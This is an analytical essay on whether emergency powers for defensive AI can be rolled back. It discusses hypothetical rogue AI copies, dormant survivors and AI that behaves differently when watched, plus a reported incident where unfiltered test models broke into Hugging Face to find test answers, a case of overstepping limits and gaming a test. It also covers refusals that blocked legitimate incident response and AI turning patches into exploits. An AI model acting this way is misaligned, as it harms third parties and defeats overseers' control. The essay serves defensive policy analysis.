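If a rogue AI's copies multiply faster than defenders can remove them, governments may consider measures far beyond lifting limits on AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organization, examines three. It covers only technical measures with global reach that the United States could perhaps carry out alone and at short notice against an AI that posed an imminent, catastrophic threat.

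One possible response to a rogue AI that has spread widely is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take roughly 150 detonations. Even then, ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and nobody could know how well the attack would work without trying it. It could also cripple the power grids, communications and computers that people would need to fight whatever survived. The detonations would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers unless they had been given a convincing explanation in advance.

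Another option is to shut down the internet, either by disrupting the systems that direct its traffic or by physically disconnecting its main junctions. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellite and private links. Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful. Disrupting traffic might be feasible, but a capable AI could find other ways to communicate, and finance, public safety and industry would lose services they depend on. At best, a shutdown would contain the AI. People would still have to eradicate it and coordinate that work without the internet.

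The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

A hunter/killer AI would need an extreme grant of emergency powers. It may need as much independence as the rogue AI to compete with it, in which case it could not be both effective and under human control. But defenders could give it entire data centers, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power wherever it could. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the limits needed to control the hunter. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is less hopeful and expects that an effective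 hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target. Neither has a working system to test, so it is still a matter of judgment whether a hunter can be both effective and controlled, which is crucial for rollback.

Digital vermin might be even harder to withdraw. Ideally they would contain a kill switch for use after the crisis, but Vermeer notes that designers might leave it out, because stopping the rogue AI could matter more than the recovery and because the AI might find the switch and use it to disable the vermin. Without a switch, releasing the vermin would grant them power that nobody could revoke.

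Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is therefore the priority. Of the three options, the least damaging would probably last longest. No government could leave the internet off for years, because the damage would be too great. But it could leave a hunting AI running if the AI caused only an occasional outage, so that measure is the most likely to outlast the outbreak.

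### Knowing that the last copy is gone

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops a rogue AI from operating freely, from neutralization, which eliminates the threat. If officials lift containment before neutralizing the threat, the AI may operate freely again.

How hard it is to neutralize a rogue AI depends on why people lost control of it. Some losses of control are accidents, for instance when many AI agents react to each other faster than people can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for these, like the ones that halt stock trading in a crash. They are easy to reset. If an AI deliberately resists control, the measures against it need to stay in force until officials have verified that it is gone, because it might leave dormant copies that restart when the restrictions are relaxed.

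Dormant copies make a quiet period hard to interpret. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that one survived, and that a survivor would have a 10% chance of revealing itself each month. After a year without any sign, the chance that one survived falls to 22%. But if a surviving copy would stay dormant until containment ends, a quiet year under containment is no evidence that it is gone, and the chance is still 50%.

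According to Gruetzemacher, the only sure way to neutralize the threat is to keep some or all containment measures in place indefinitely. Replacing the network and computing equipment could also give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher doubts that a society would choose such a course unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. Most governments would have to relax containment without being sure, and they could do so more safely if they could reimpose it within hours.

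Governments and AI developers are poorly prepared for a loss of control over AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that governments and developers had no common framework for judging warning signs, and that containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. The study recommends that developers write escalation procedures, practice them regularly, and prepare quick, flexible containment measures.

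Those recommendations would help with ending an emergency as well as starting one, because people can't tell when the danger has fallen below the level that starts an emergency unless they have agreed on that level. As in Kang and colleagues' design for ransomware, the procedure that lets defensive AI act alone could also specify when that permission ends, such as after a number of weeks without a detection and a successful drill in restoring the permission.

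Officials would also need to know who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need for deciding on an international response. It also matters for rollback, because a government can agree to call off an adversary AI it directs, but nobody can make that agreement for a rogue AI.

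### Which losses of control have an end

The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of severity.

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. The damage stays below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering. Containing it is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost.
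- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent. It means human extinction.

A deviation ends, often without anyone lifting limits in an emergency. Bounded loss of control can also end. Restoring the limits matters most in this case, because the crisis is bad enough to justify lifting them and some people remain afterwards to do it. After strict loss of control, nobody would be left to restore them.

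The steady population of ten copies doesn't fit this scheme well, because each outbreak might be only a deviation but the series would never end. The playbook rates 12 scenarios from the literature on severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). It uses economic impact as a stand-in for both, so it is not well suited to identifying a mild threat that never ends.

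Stix and colleagues discuss a danger that outlasts any single event. They expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems more access and authority, until society is in a "state of vulnerability" where advanced systems could cause a loss of control as soon as something triggered it. Solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, would not be enough to end this state, because ordinary malfunctions could still be a trigger. Society would have to hold the danger in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

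This supports the first step of the argument for permanence, that the threat persists, but it counts against the conclusion. One of the playbook's main recommendations is to give AI systems only the permissions they need for a task. A defensive AI with broad standing authority over many networks would make them more vulnerable if it malfunctioned. On this view, a danger that never ends is a reason to keep limits on AI permanently, with only short, narrow exceptions.

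### Many defenders that never stand down

On a more optimistic view, a world full of defensive AI could withstand individual rogue systems. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption supports this view if defenders hold most of the world's resources. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if defenses could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, even open-source AI would no longer threaten human survival. Governments could then tolerate a steady supply of rogue systems instead of controlling every developer and download, as long as defenders removed the systems quickly and none did irreparable harm first.

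One objection is that such defenders could never stand down. In the starting case, suppose they relax after a few good years and the removal rate drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The ten copies become about 500 within half a year. If the defenders then return to their old pace, they need another 13 weeks to bring the number below 20. Society could survive that if each copy did limited damage. But one lapse would be enough to cause a permanent loss if a few hundred copies working together could seize something that people could not take back.

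This reply is right about vigilance, but defenders can stay on watch without keeping their AI unrestricted. If restoring human approval lowers the removal rate from 0.5 to 0.35, the number of copies settles at 20 instead of 10. If better security also halves the copying rate, the number settles at 12. Many governments might accept two extra copies, or even ten, in exchange for human control over the defensive AI. The population would grow without a stable limit only if approval reduced the removal rate to 0.2 or less.

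Rollback therefore depends on whether a *limited* defensive AI can remove copies faster than they multiply. Defenders could test this by restoring approval requirements on a few networks first and comparing removal times there with those elsewhere. The test would be imperfect, because copies move between networks and a capable rogue AI might behave differently while being watched. Officials would still learn more from it than from waiting for the last copy to disappear.

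Unrestricted defenders could also go rogue themselves. In the example, there are 20 copies when approval is required. Lifting the limits halves that number only if new rogue systems keep appearing at three a week. If some of the hunting AIs escaped control and added another three a week, the total would settle at 6/0.3 = 20, the same as with approval required.

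## Firefox in 2026: does the supply of security flaws run out?

Self-copying AI is still hypothetical, but attackers already break into computers through flaws in ordinary software. If defenders could find and fix nearly all of those flaws, the emergency could end even if the attackers remained. Some of the best data on whether this is possible comes from the web browser Firefox, because its code is public and its maker, Mozilla, has been using advanced AI to search it for flaws since February 2026.

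### The claim that flaws are finite

In April 2026, Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that the defects in software like Firefox are finite and that defenders can finally find them all. Until then, software companies had quietly accepted that they could never eliminate every flaw, because a browser was too large to check completely and an attacker needed only one way in. They tried instead to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them.

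Attackers lose much of their advantage when flaws become easy to find. Suppose it takes a skilled person six months to find one serious flaw. An attacker can spend those months on whichever part of the browser looks weakest, while a defender would have to spend as long on every part. Automated testing helped defenders, but it missed flaws that an expert could find by reading the code. If AI can find those too, the defender can search the whole browser, and the attacker may spend six months finding a flaw that Mozilla has already fixed.

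Mozilla is optimistic because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find every category of flaw that people can, but found none that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla therefore doubts that stronger models will uncover entirely new kinds of flaw, especially since its engineers design Firefox in modules that people can reason about. In a footnote, it admits that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and flaws could multiply faster than anyone finds them.

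At first, the number of security fixes in Firefox rose sharply. Willison (2026), in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, reproduced figures from Mozilla's chart, which shows 17 to 31 fixes in each month of 2025, 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. The April total exceeded the 258 fixes in all of 2025. Mythos Preview had identified 271 of the flaws fixed in April, and all 271 fixes shipped in Firefox 150.

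### How Mozilla checked the findings

These numbers would mean little if many of the flaws weren't real. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla's earlier trials with older models produced too many false alarms to be useful. Besides better models, the main improvement was a harness, which is software that gives a model tools and instructions and lets it run tests. The model writes a test case for each possible flaw and runs it to see whether Firefox misbehaves. It drops any flaw it can't reproduce.

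Mozilla ran many of these searches at once on temporary virtual machines, each aimed at one file. The rest of the pipeline removed duplicates, tracked and ranked the findings, and got fixes to users. People still did much of this work, and more than 100 contributed code.

A confirmed flaw may not be enough for an attack. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to get out of it. When Mozilla used AI models to search for ways out, it allowed them to treat the process as already taken over. Many of the 423 fixes therefore blocked one stage of a possible attack.

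The logs also show that the AI tried many times to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, which are shared templates for objects in the browser's JavaScript code. Researchers had previously escaped this way. Mozilla had responded by freezing the prototypes instead of fixing each case separately, and the freeze stopped the AI's attempts. A design change of this kind protects users even from flaws that nobody has found, so a browser could become safe enough without anyone finding every flaw.

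### What came after April

Mozilla's chart stops at April, but a later statement allows a rough estimate for the following months. According to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), Mozilla reported in late October that it had released over seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. It made 198 fixes from February to October 2025, and seven times that is 1,386. Subtracting the 560 fixes from February to April 2026 leaves 826 for May to October, or about 138 a month. If Mozilla's comparison ended in September, the estimate is about 129 a month.

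So the average from May to October was at least about 130 a month, roughly six times the 2025 rate. That may be far below April's peak, but the true average could be higher, because "over seven times" sets only a minimum. The average also doesn't show whether the number was still falling by October.

The published list for Firefox 159, released on October 27, is more detailed. It contains 167 flaws, of which Mozilla rated 108 as high severity and none as critical, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). Mozilla's staff reported 102 of the 167 flaws, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24.

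The figure of 167 can't be fairly compared with the length of earlier lists, because Mozilla used to group the memory flaws its staff found under a single entry. By October it was issuing a separate advisory for each one, according to a note in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). If staff found 30 such flaws and outsiders found 10, the list would have had 11 entries under the old practice and 40 under the new one.

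The old rule had caused the opposite confusion. When the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about the April results in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), a commenter objected that the release notes credited only three bugs to Claude. Grouping probably explains much of the difference. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that such counts are not a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to list flaws they find themselves.

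On November 5, OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, all of which Mozilla classed as high severity. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Mozilla reproducible tests and proposed patches. The model also showed that 30 known problems were worse than previously thought. Some of the 81 may be among the 41 that OpenAI reported for Firefox 159, so adding the two figures could count some flaws twice.

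Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, said GPT-6 Cyber found these flaws even after Firefox had been hardened with "multiple generations of frontier models", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). In April, Mozilla had said it could see light at the end of the tunnel, but seven months later there were still dozens of serious flaws left to find.

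### Draining, deepening or refilling

This record has three possible explanations. Defenders may be using up a fixed supply of flaws. The supply may be fixed but larger than it looks, so that each stronger model finds flaws that earlier models could not. Or programmers may be adding new flaws as fast as AI removes the old ones.

Mozilla could tell these apart by repeating scans. It would set aside one version of Firefox, search it thoroughly with one model, and then change one thing at a time.

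| Next scan | If the stock is draining | If stronger models reach deeper | If new code refills the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same version | Few new flaws | Few new flaws | Few new flaws |
| Stronger model, same version | Few new flaws | Many new flaws | Few new flaws |
| Same model, later version | Few new flaws | Few new flaws | Many, mostly in changed code |

The first of these scans would show whether the model had found nearly all the flaws it can find, though it would not decide between the three. Suppose one scan finds 100 flaws and a second, independent scan finds 80, of which 60 were also in the first. The second scan found 60% of the flaws already known. If it found the same share of all the flaws the model can find, the total is 80/0.6, or about 133. The two scans together found 120, so about 13 are left. If the scans had only 8 flaws in common, the estimated total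 would be 80/0.08 = 1,000. The scans together would have found 172 of those, leaving about 828.

This method underestimates the total if some flaws are much harder to find than others, and it cannot estimate how many flaws only a better model could find. It also works only if the tools stay the same. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026), Anthropic's first scan of Firefox identified over a dozen flaws, and Mozilla's engineers then used their knowledge of the browser to find dozens more. The model, the tools and the code all changed between February and November, so Mozilla's published figures are a poor substitute for a controlled test.

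The flaws that Mozilla made public in May included one that was 15 years old and another that was 20, so at least part of the stock is very old. Mozilla also maintains older versions of Firefox that receive security fixes but few other changes. When it fixed 167 flaws in Firefox 159, it also fixed 145 in the version based on Firefox 153, from July 2026, and 80 in the one based on Firefox 115, from 2023, according to Clubic's *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité*.

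If the shorter lists are subsets of the longest one, almost half of the flaws were already in the code in 2023. At most 22 entered the code after Firefox 153, and the real number may be lower because Mozilla might not fix every minor flaw in its older versions. New code is adding flaws, but most of the flaws AI was finding in October had been there for some time.

The 81 flaws from GPT-6 Cyber favor the second reading. The counts from the three models don't show that the supply has peaked, because they aren't comparable. The 22 flaws that led to fixes after the first scan with Claude Opus 4.6 came from an early trial, the 271 from Mythos Preview came from a much larger search, and the 81 from GPT-6 Cyber include only high-severity flaws. But they do show that one model running out of findings is weak evidence that the next will find nothing.

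Mozilla could still be right that the supply of flaws is finite. Of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159, 97 were use-after-free flaws, a familiar kind in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. This fits Mozilla's prediction that better models would find known kinds of flaw in less obvious places. Rewriting the affected code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, could remove whole groups of flaws at once, but Mozilla says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of older code.

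New flaws don't necessarily keep the threat from fading either. Flaws don't copy themselves, so they follow a simpler version of the formula for rogue AI. If programmers add n flaws a month and defenders remove a share f of those present each month, the number settles at n/f. With 20 new flaws a month, it settles at 40 if defenders remove half each month, and at 400 if they remove only 5%. Mozilla now checks new changes for flaws as well, which should reduce n.

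### How a fix can help an attacker

Every fix also gives attackers a clue, so a team that fixes hundreds of flaws in a month publishes hundreds of clues. Firefox's code is public, and attackers can compare it before and after a change to find the flaw, as exploit_agent does with web applications. They can then use the flaw against users who haven't yet installed the new version. Security engineers call this period the patch gap.

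Using those clues once took considerable skill. Ament, Edelman and Barry of the research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could use them (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). They gave the model only information available when each version of Firefox came out. It successfully attacked all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. A user would only have had to open the attacker's web page for a file to be stolen from their computer.

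Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours, though the researchers had spent over $100,000 on their Firefox work overall. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about the same total spending. No safeguards interfered, and the researchers think a real attacker would have looked much the same to the companies running the model.

Mozilla has seen signs of the same ability. According to Antipov, it found that GLM 5.3 could probably turn some of the fixes for flaws that more powerful models had discovered into exploits. Mozilla now keeps certain tests secret until the fix is out, because a test that checks whether a flaw has returned can reveal how to trigger it. It also plans to stagger its fixes, so that if an attacker needs one flaw to take over a web page's process and another to leave the sandbox, the fixes don't reveal both in the same week.

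Staggering will make attacks harder but won't prevent them all. In Epoch AI's attacks on the most recent versions, the model combined a flaw addressed by a published fix with a second flaw that was not public. Mozilla fixed the second flaw in Firefox 159, but another attacker may find one to replace it.

Speed is probably the better protection. Firefox used to have a major release every four weeks with one scheduled update in between. In May, Mozilla decided to move to weekly updates (Meehan 2026, *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*). A week may still be too long. If a fix is visible for seven days before its release and an attacker needs two days to turn it into an exploit, users are exposed for five days, plus however long they take to restart the browser.

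### Software that is harder to fix

Most software is in a worse position than Firefox. Anthropic chose the browser for its study *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. Firefox downloads updates automatically, and users only have to restart it. Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, but only if they can write patches and deliver them quickly.

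A grid company often can't install a fix right away. It may have to wait for planned maintenance before it updates a substation controller, and test the update first in case it causes an outage. Once the fix is published, attackers can start working out how to exploit the flaw, even if the company can't install the fix yet. OpenAI's models have already found flaws in this kind of software. On a mock power plant run by the industrial security company Dragos, they found two previously unknown flaws in a program that manages data for protective relays, the devices that determine when a circuit breaker should trip.

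Projects run by volunteers have trouble even earlier, because someone has to write the fix. If a project has two volunteers who can each repair four flaws a month, a list of 100 will take them more than a year. Patches proposed by AI can shorten that, but a person who knows the code should still check them. An AI can also produce plausible false reports much faster than volunteers can dismiss them.

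Other large projects can also receive many flaw reports at once. GPT-6 Cyber produced working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, and 588 of them were previously unknown, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. An earlier OpenAI model using the same research tool had managed 166, as Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with candidate patches. Once the kernel is repaired, someone still has to install it on every affected machine.

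### How each new model could restart the emergency

Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber were initially available only to selected users, which gave defenders time to act before most attackers had anything as good. That head start ends when an open-weight model catches up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM 5.3, was about as capable in cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

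In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two groups may have measured the lag differently, so it has not necessarily grown again since the summer. On either estimate, attackers could have an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Cyber by the middle of 2027.

Whether this causes an emergency depends on how quickly defenders use their head start. Let L be the lag in months, and D the number of months defenders need to find the flaws that a new model can reveal, fix them and install the fixes. If D is shorter than L, the flaws are gone before most attackers can find them; otherwise, the software is exposed for D − L months. Then a stronger model appears and the process starts again. About seven months passed between Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber, so the illustrative cases below assume a new generation every seven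 months.

| Illustrative case | D (months) | L (months) | Exposed in each seven-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with automatic updates | 2 | 6 | Never |
| Utility | 9 | 6 | 3 months |
| Utility, shorter lag | 9 | 4 | 5 months |
| Software with few maintainers | 14 | 6 | Always |

The same technology could thus pose no emergency for a browser, a recurring one for a utility and a permanent one for neglected software. For neglected software, D − L is eight months, so each period of exposure is still going on when the next begins. The threat therefore persists even if each generation reveals only a finite number of flaws.

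The table leaves out the patch gap, which exposes even the browser for some days after each fix. It also covers only attackers who wait for open-weight models. A state with its own advanced AI, or a thief who steals a closed model, would lag much less or not at all. But if each generation of AI finds fewer serious flaws than the last, later emergencies should be milder, and some may not justify lifting any limits.

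For the utility in the second row, the threat is at least fairly predictable. Companies announce new open-weight models publicly, and testers can measure their cyber ability within weeks. Instead of guessing λ from its own few crises, the utility could restore human approval during the four quieter months and prepare to lift it again when a capable model appears. It could also try to shorten D. Cutting D from nine months to six would remove the exposed period and would not require an AI that acts without approval, as people at Mozilla reviewed the patches even in April.

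## The Hugging Face intrusion: defenders with limits against an attacker without them

Once an attacker is inside a company's network, the company has to remove the attacker and then work out what it touched. AI can do much of this work if its limits allow it. In July 2026, the security team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found that the limits on leading commercial models blocked this work.

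### Five days in July

The intrusion ran from Thursday, July 9, to Monday, July 13. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts about 17,600 actions by the intruder, an autonomous AI system. Almost two-thirds of them took place on the weekend, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several security tools had detected signs of trouble, but nobody connected them in time. Once the team recognized the attack, it cut off the intruder's network access, closed the flaws and began replacing passwords and other credentials.

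The team also needed to know which systems and credentials the intruder had reached. It submitted the attack records to commercial models hosted by their developers, but safety filters blocked the requests. Noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days.

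Hugging Face still didn't know whose AI had attacked it. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking ability with reduced refusals and without the filters it uses in its products. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face; they were looking there for the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, 12 days before the intrusion began, but OpenAI staff on call decided that the test could continue.

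This episode had an unusually clear end because the AI belonged to a company that wanted to stop it. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and cut off its researchers' access. A criminal group or hostile state would very likely not have done the same, and Hugging Face would have had to guess whether the attacker was coming back.

### What the refusals cost

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that American companies shouldn't limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that each refusal forces an analyst to work manually while the attacker loses nothing. Cisco sells security products, but its description matches what happened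 to Hugging Face's team.

It is much less clear that the penalty was large. Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the time between the first refusal and the switch to GLM-5.2. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* quotes Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face as saying that the model helped the company contain the attack very quickly. It also quotes the writer Dwarkesh Patel, who read both OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation and saw no evidence that open models provided significant defense in real time. ChinaTalk concludes that the team mostly used GLM-5.2 to investigate afterwards. Containment and investigation may have overlapped, since OpenAI found both under way when it contacted Hugging Face.

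If ChinaTalk is right, the refusals mainly delayed Hugging Face's understanding of the attack. Such a delay can still do harm, because a stolen password works until someone revokes it. Suppose an analysis takes 6 hours with a suitable model and 72 hours by hand, and that setting up a replacement model takes 12 hours. A refusal then delays the analysis by 12 hours at a company that can run its own model, and by 66 hours at one that can't. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run its own model, unlike many smaller companies.

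A defender can also make the delay less harmful. It can replace every password without finding out which ones the intruder stole, and rebuild its machines from clean copies without tracing every change. Neither measure requires an AI model to analyze attack code. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked. Rob T. Lee, a co-author, writes for the security training organization SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because stray test code looked just like real malware.

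Hugging Face lost more time before any model refused a request than it lost to the refusals. The intruder was active for four and a half days, including a whole weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. An earlier alert would probably have prevented more damage than a model without refusals.

The attack is also evidence for keeping limits. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails in its products would have detected the models' behavior as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but it had switched those guardrails off for the test, and another company was harmed as a result. In the grid company's calculation, that damage would be part of h, the harm from leaving AI unrestricted. OpenAI afterwards imposed strict controls on its research systems even though they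 slowed its work, so a developer will sometimes restore limits despite such a penalty. But it said the controls would stay in place while the flaws are fixed, so they are a temporary restriction rather than a lasting rollback.

### Judging the request or the person

A responder trying to understand a piece of attack code may send a model almost the same text as an attacker trying to improve it. Cyber Security News argues that a prompt contains no reliable signal to distinguish the two. CTech notes that a model's answers could also help both, since an explanation that helps a researcher understand an attack could help an attacker refine it. A better filter would make fewer mistakes, but it couldn't eliminate them if it judged only the text.

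The same difficulty affects more routine work. *Open models, open harnesses, open security* describes a team that asked Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to review the security of its own project. One tool stopped early, and the other tried to switch to a less capable model. The request was ordinary for a software developer, but because the project was open source, an attacker could have submitted the same code with the same request.

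The problem therefore seems to be more how the developers applied the limit than that they had one. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A developer can consider who is asking instead of how the request is worded, as OpenAI did when it added Hugging Face to its trusted-access program for vetted security teams.

If Hugging Face had joined before the attack, it might have avoided the detour. But OpenAI announced the offer on July 21, eight days after the intrusion ended, and the offer covers only OpenAI's models, while the models that refused were apparently Anthropic's. The offer also doesn't solve the problem of secrecy. Attack records can contain working passwords, which a company may not want to send to anyone else, and Hugging Face would have been sending them to the company whose models had stolen them.

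A provider may also lose the ability to offer any access. *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), describes a US export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, which in effect disabled the models for every customer. Trusted access is therefore a good way to keep a model from mistakenly refusing known defenders, but it does little to guarantee that the model will be available during an attack.

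### An exception that stays installed

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and vet a capable model that they can run themselves, and to have it ready before an incident. Lee puts it more bluntly: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." In *When Frontier Models Say No*, Mari DeGrazia, who teaches digital forensics, recommends keeping both hosted and self-run models, because hosted models are usually the most capable. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that companies should test hosted models on real malicious files during drills, so that they discover refusals before an incident.

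The intrusion lasted five days, but this advice has no end date. By switching to GLM-5.2, Hugging Face in effect gave itself emergency access that no developer had approved or could revoke. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, sees this as an advantage, and told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business depends on open models, but a company that has lost its tools during an attack has an obvious reason to keep a replacement.

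This looks like an exception becoming permanent within a week, as the argument for permanence predicts, but keeping the model does little harm if it only reads records on an isolated machine. It can't disconnect a customer by mistake, and deleting Hugging Face's copy would not take GLM-5.2 away from attackers. With h close to zero, such a tool is worth keeping under the grid company's rule even if crises are rare. An exception that lasts because it does little harm is much less worrying than one that lasts because defenders are afraid to ever stand down.

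However, an employee or intruder might also use the model that reads the records to attack software. Epoch AI got working attacks on Firefox from GLM-5.2's successor. A company can reduce this danger by keeping the model installed but switched off, and having a named person approve each use and withdraw permission when the incident is over. Starting the model would take minutes, so defenders could regain access quickly.

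Governments could also take away the option of using a Chinese model. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that an American ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that refused to help. Sherman accepts that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, a hidden weakness that its makers or others could exploit later, which is a good reason to vet such models before an incident.

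### Why defenders can't copy attackers

The refusals concerned what a model would analyze. Defenders must also decide whether to let AI change their systems without approval, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that they can do so as freely as attackers. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, made the argument in its September 2026 piece *One does not simply defend agentically*.

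An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the attack either works or fails, and it can easily try again after a failure. A defender's AI often gets no such signal, since a network that shows no sign of attack may still contain an undetected intruder. It also works on the live systems it is supposed to protect, where a bad update can cut off every employee who works from home. Some board members would see little difference between a defensive mistake that takes down the company's computers and an attack that does the same. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Chismon's conclusion that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

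This supports the claim that limits put defenders at a disadvantage, and it gives a reason to expect the disadvantage to last. But it undermines the further claim that the disadvantage will lead defenders to keep their AI unrestricted. If a mistaken defense can do as much damage as the attack, a sensible company will keep many of its limits even during a crisis, so it will have fewer to restore afterwards.

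The NCSC suggests judging each defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Reading copied attack records is low risk, while disconnecting a substation is high risk. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Chismon also wants research into how to prove that an apparently safe action is safe. For example, AI might analyze traffic records to show that a company knows every route its customers use to connect. The company could then let an agent block other routes automatically as an ordinary rule, without having to declare or end an emergency.

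Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs disputes that attackers are so free. In Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, Krell argues that a careless agent can expose an attacker to arrest, whereas an engineer whose agent breaks the network may face discipline or a lawsuit but not usually arrest. Krell proposes that companies approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance and keep human approval for the rest. The threat of arrest does little to deter states and doesn't apply to models that no operator is directing, as in July. Advance approval is a sound proposal regardless, because it removes delay where a mistake is easy to undo.

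The NCSC is itself planning a permanent system. Its Cyber Shield would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, and would automatically block known malicious websites and networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the agency expects serious difficulty delivering it. If it works, Britain will have given defensive AI permanent powers through ordinary planning, with time to set limits on them, rather than by extending an emergency measure.

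### Continuous attackers and separate crises

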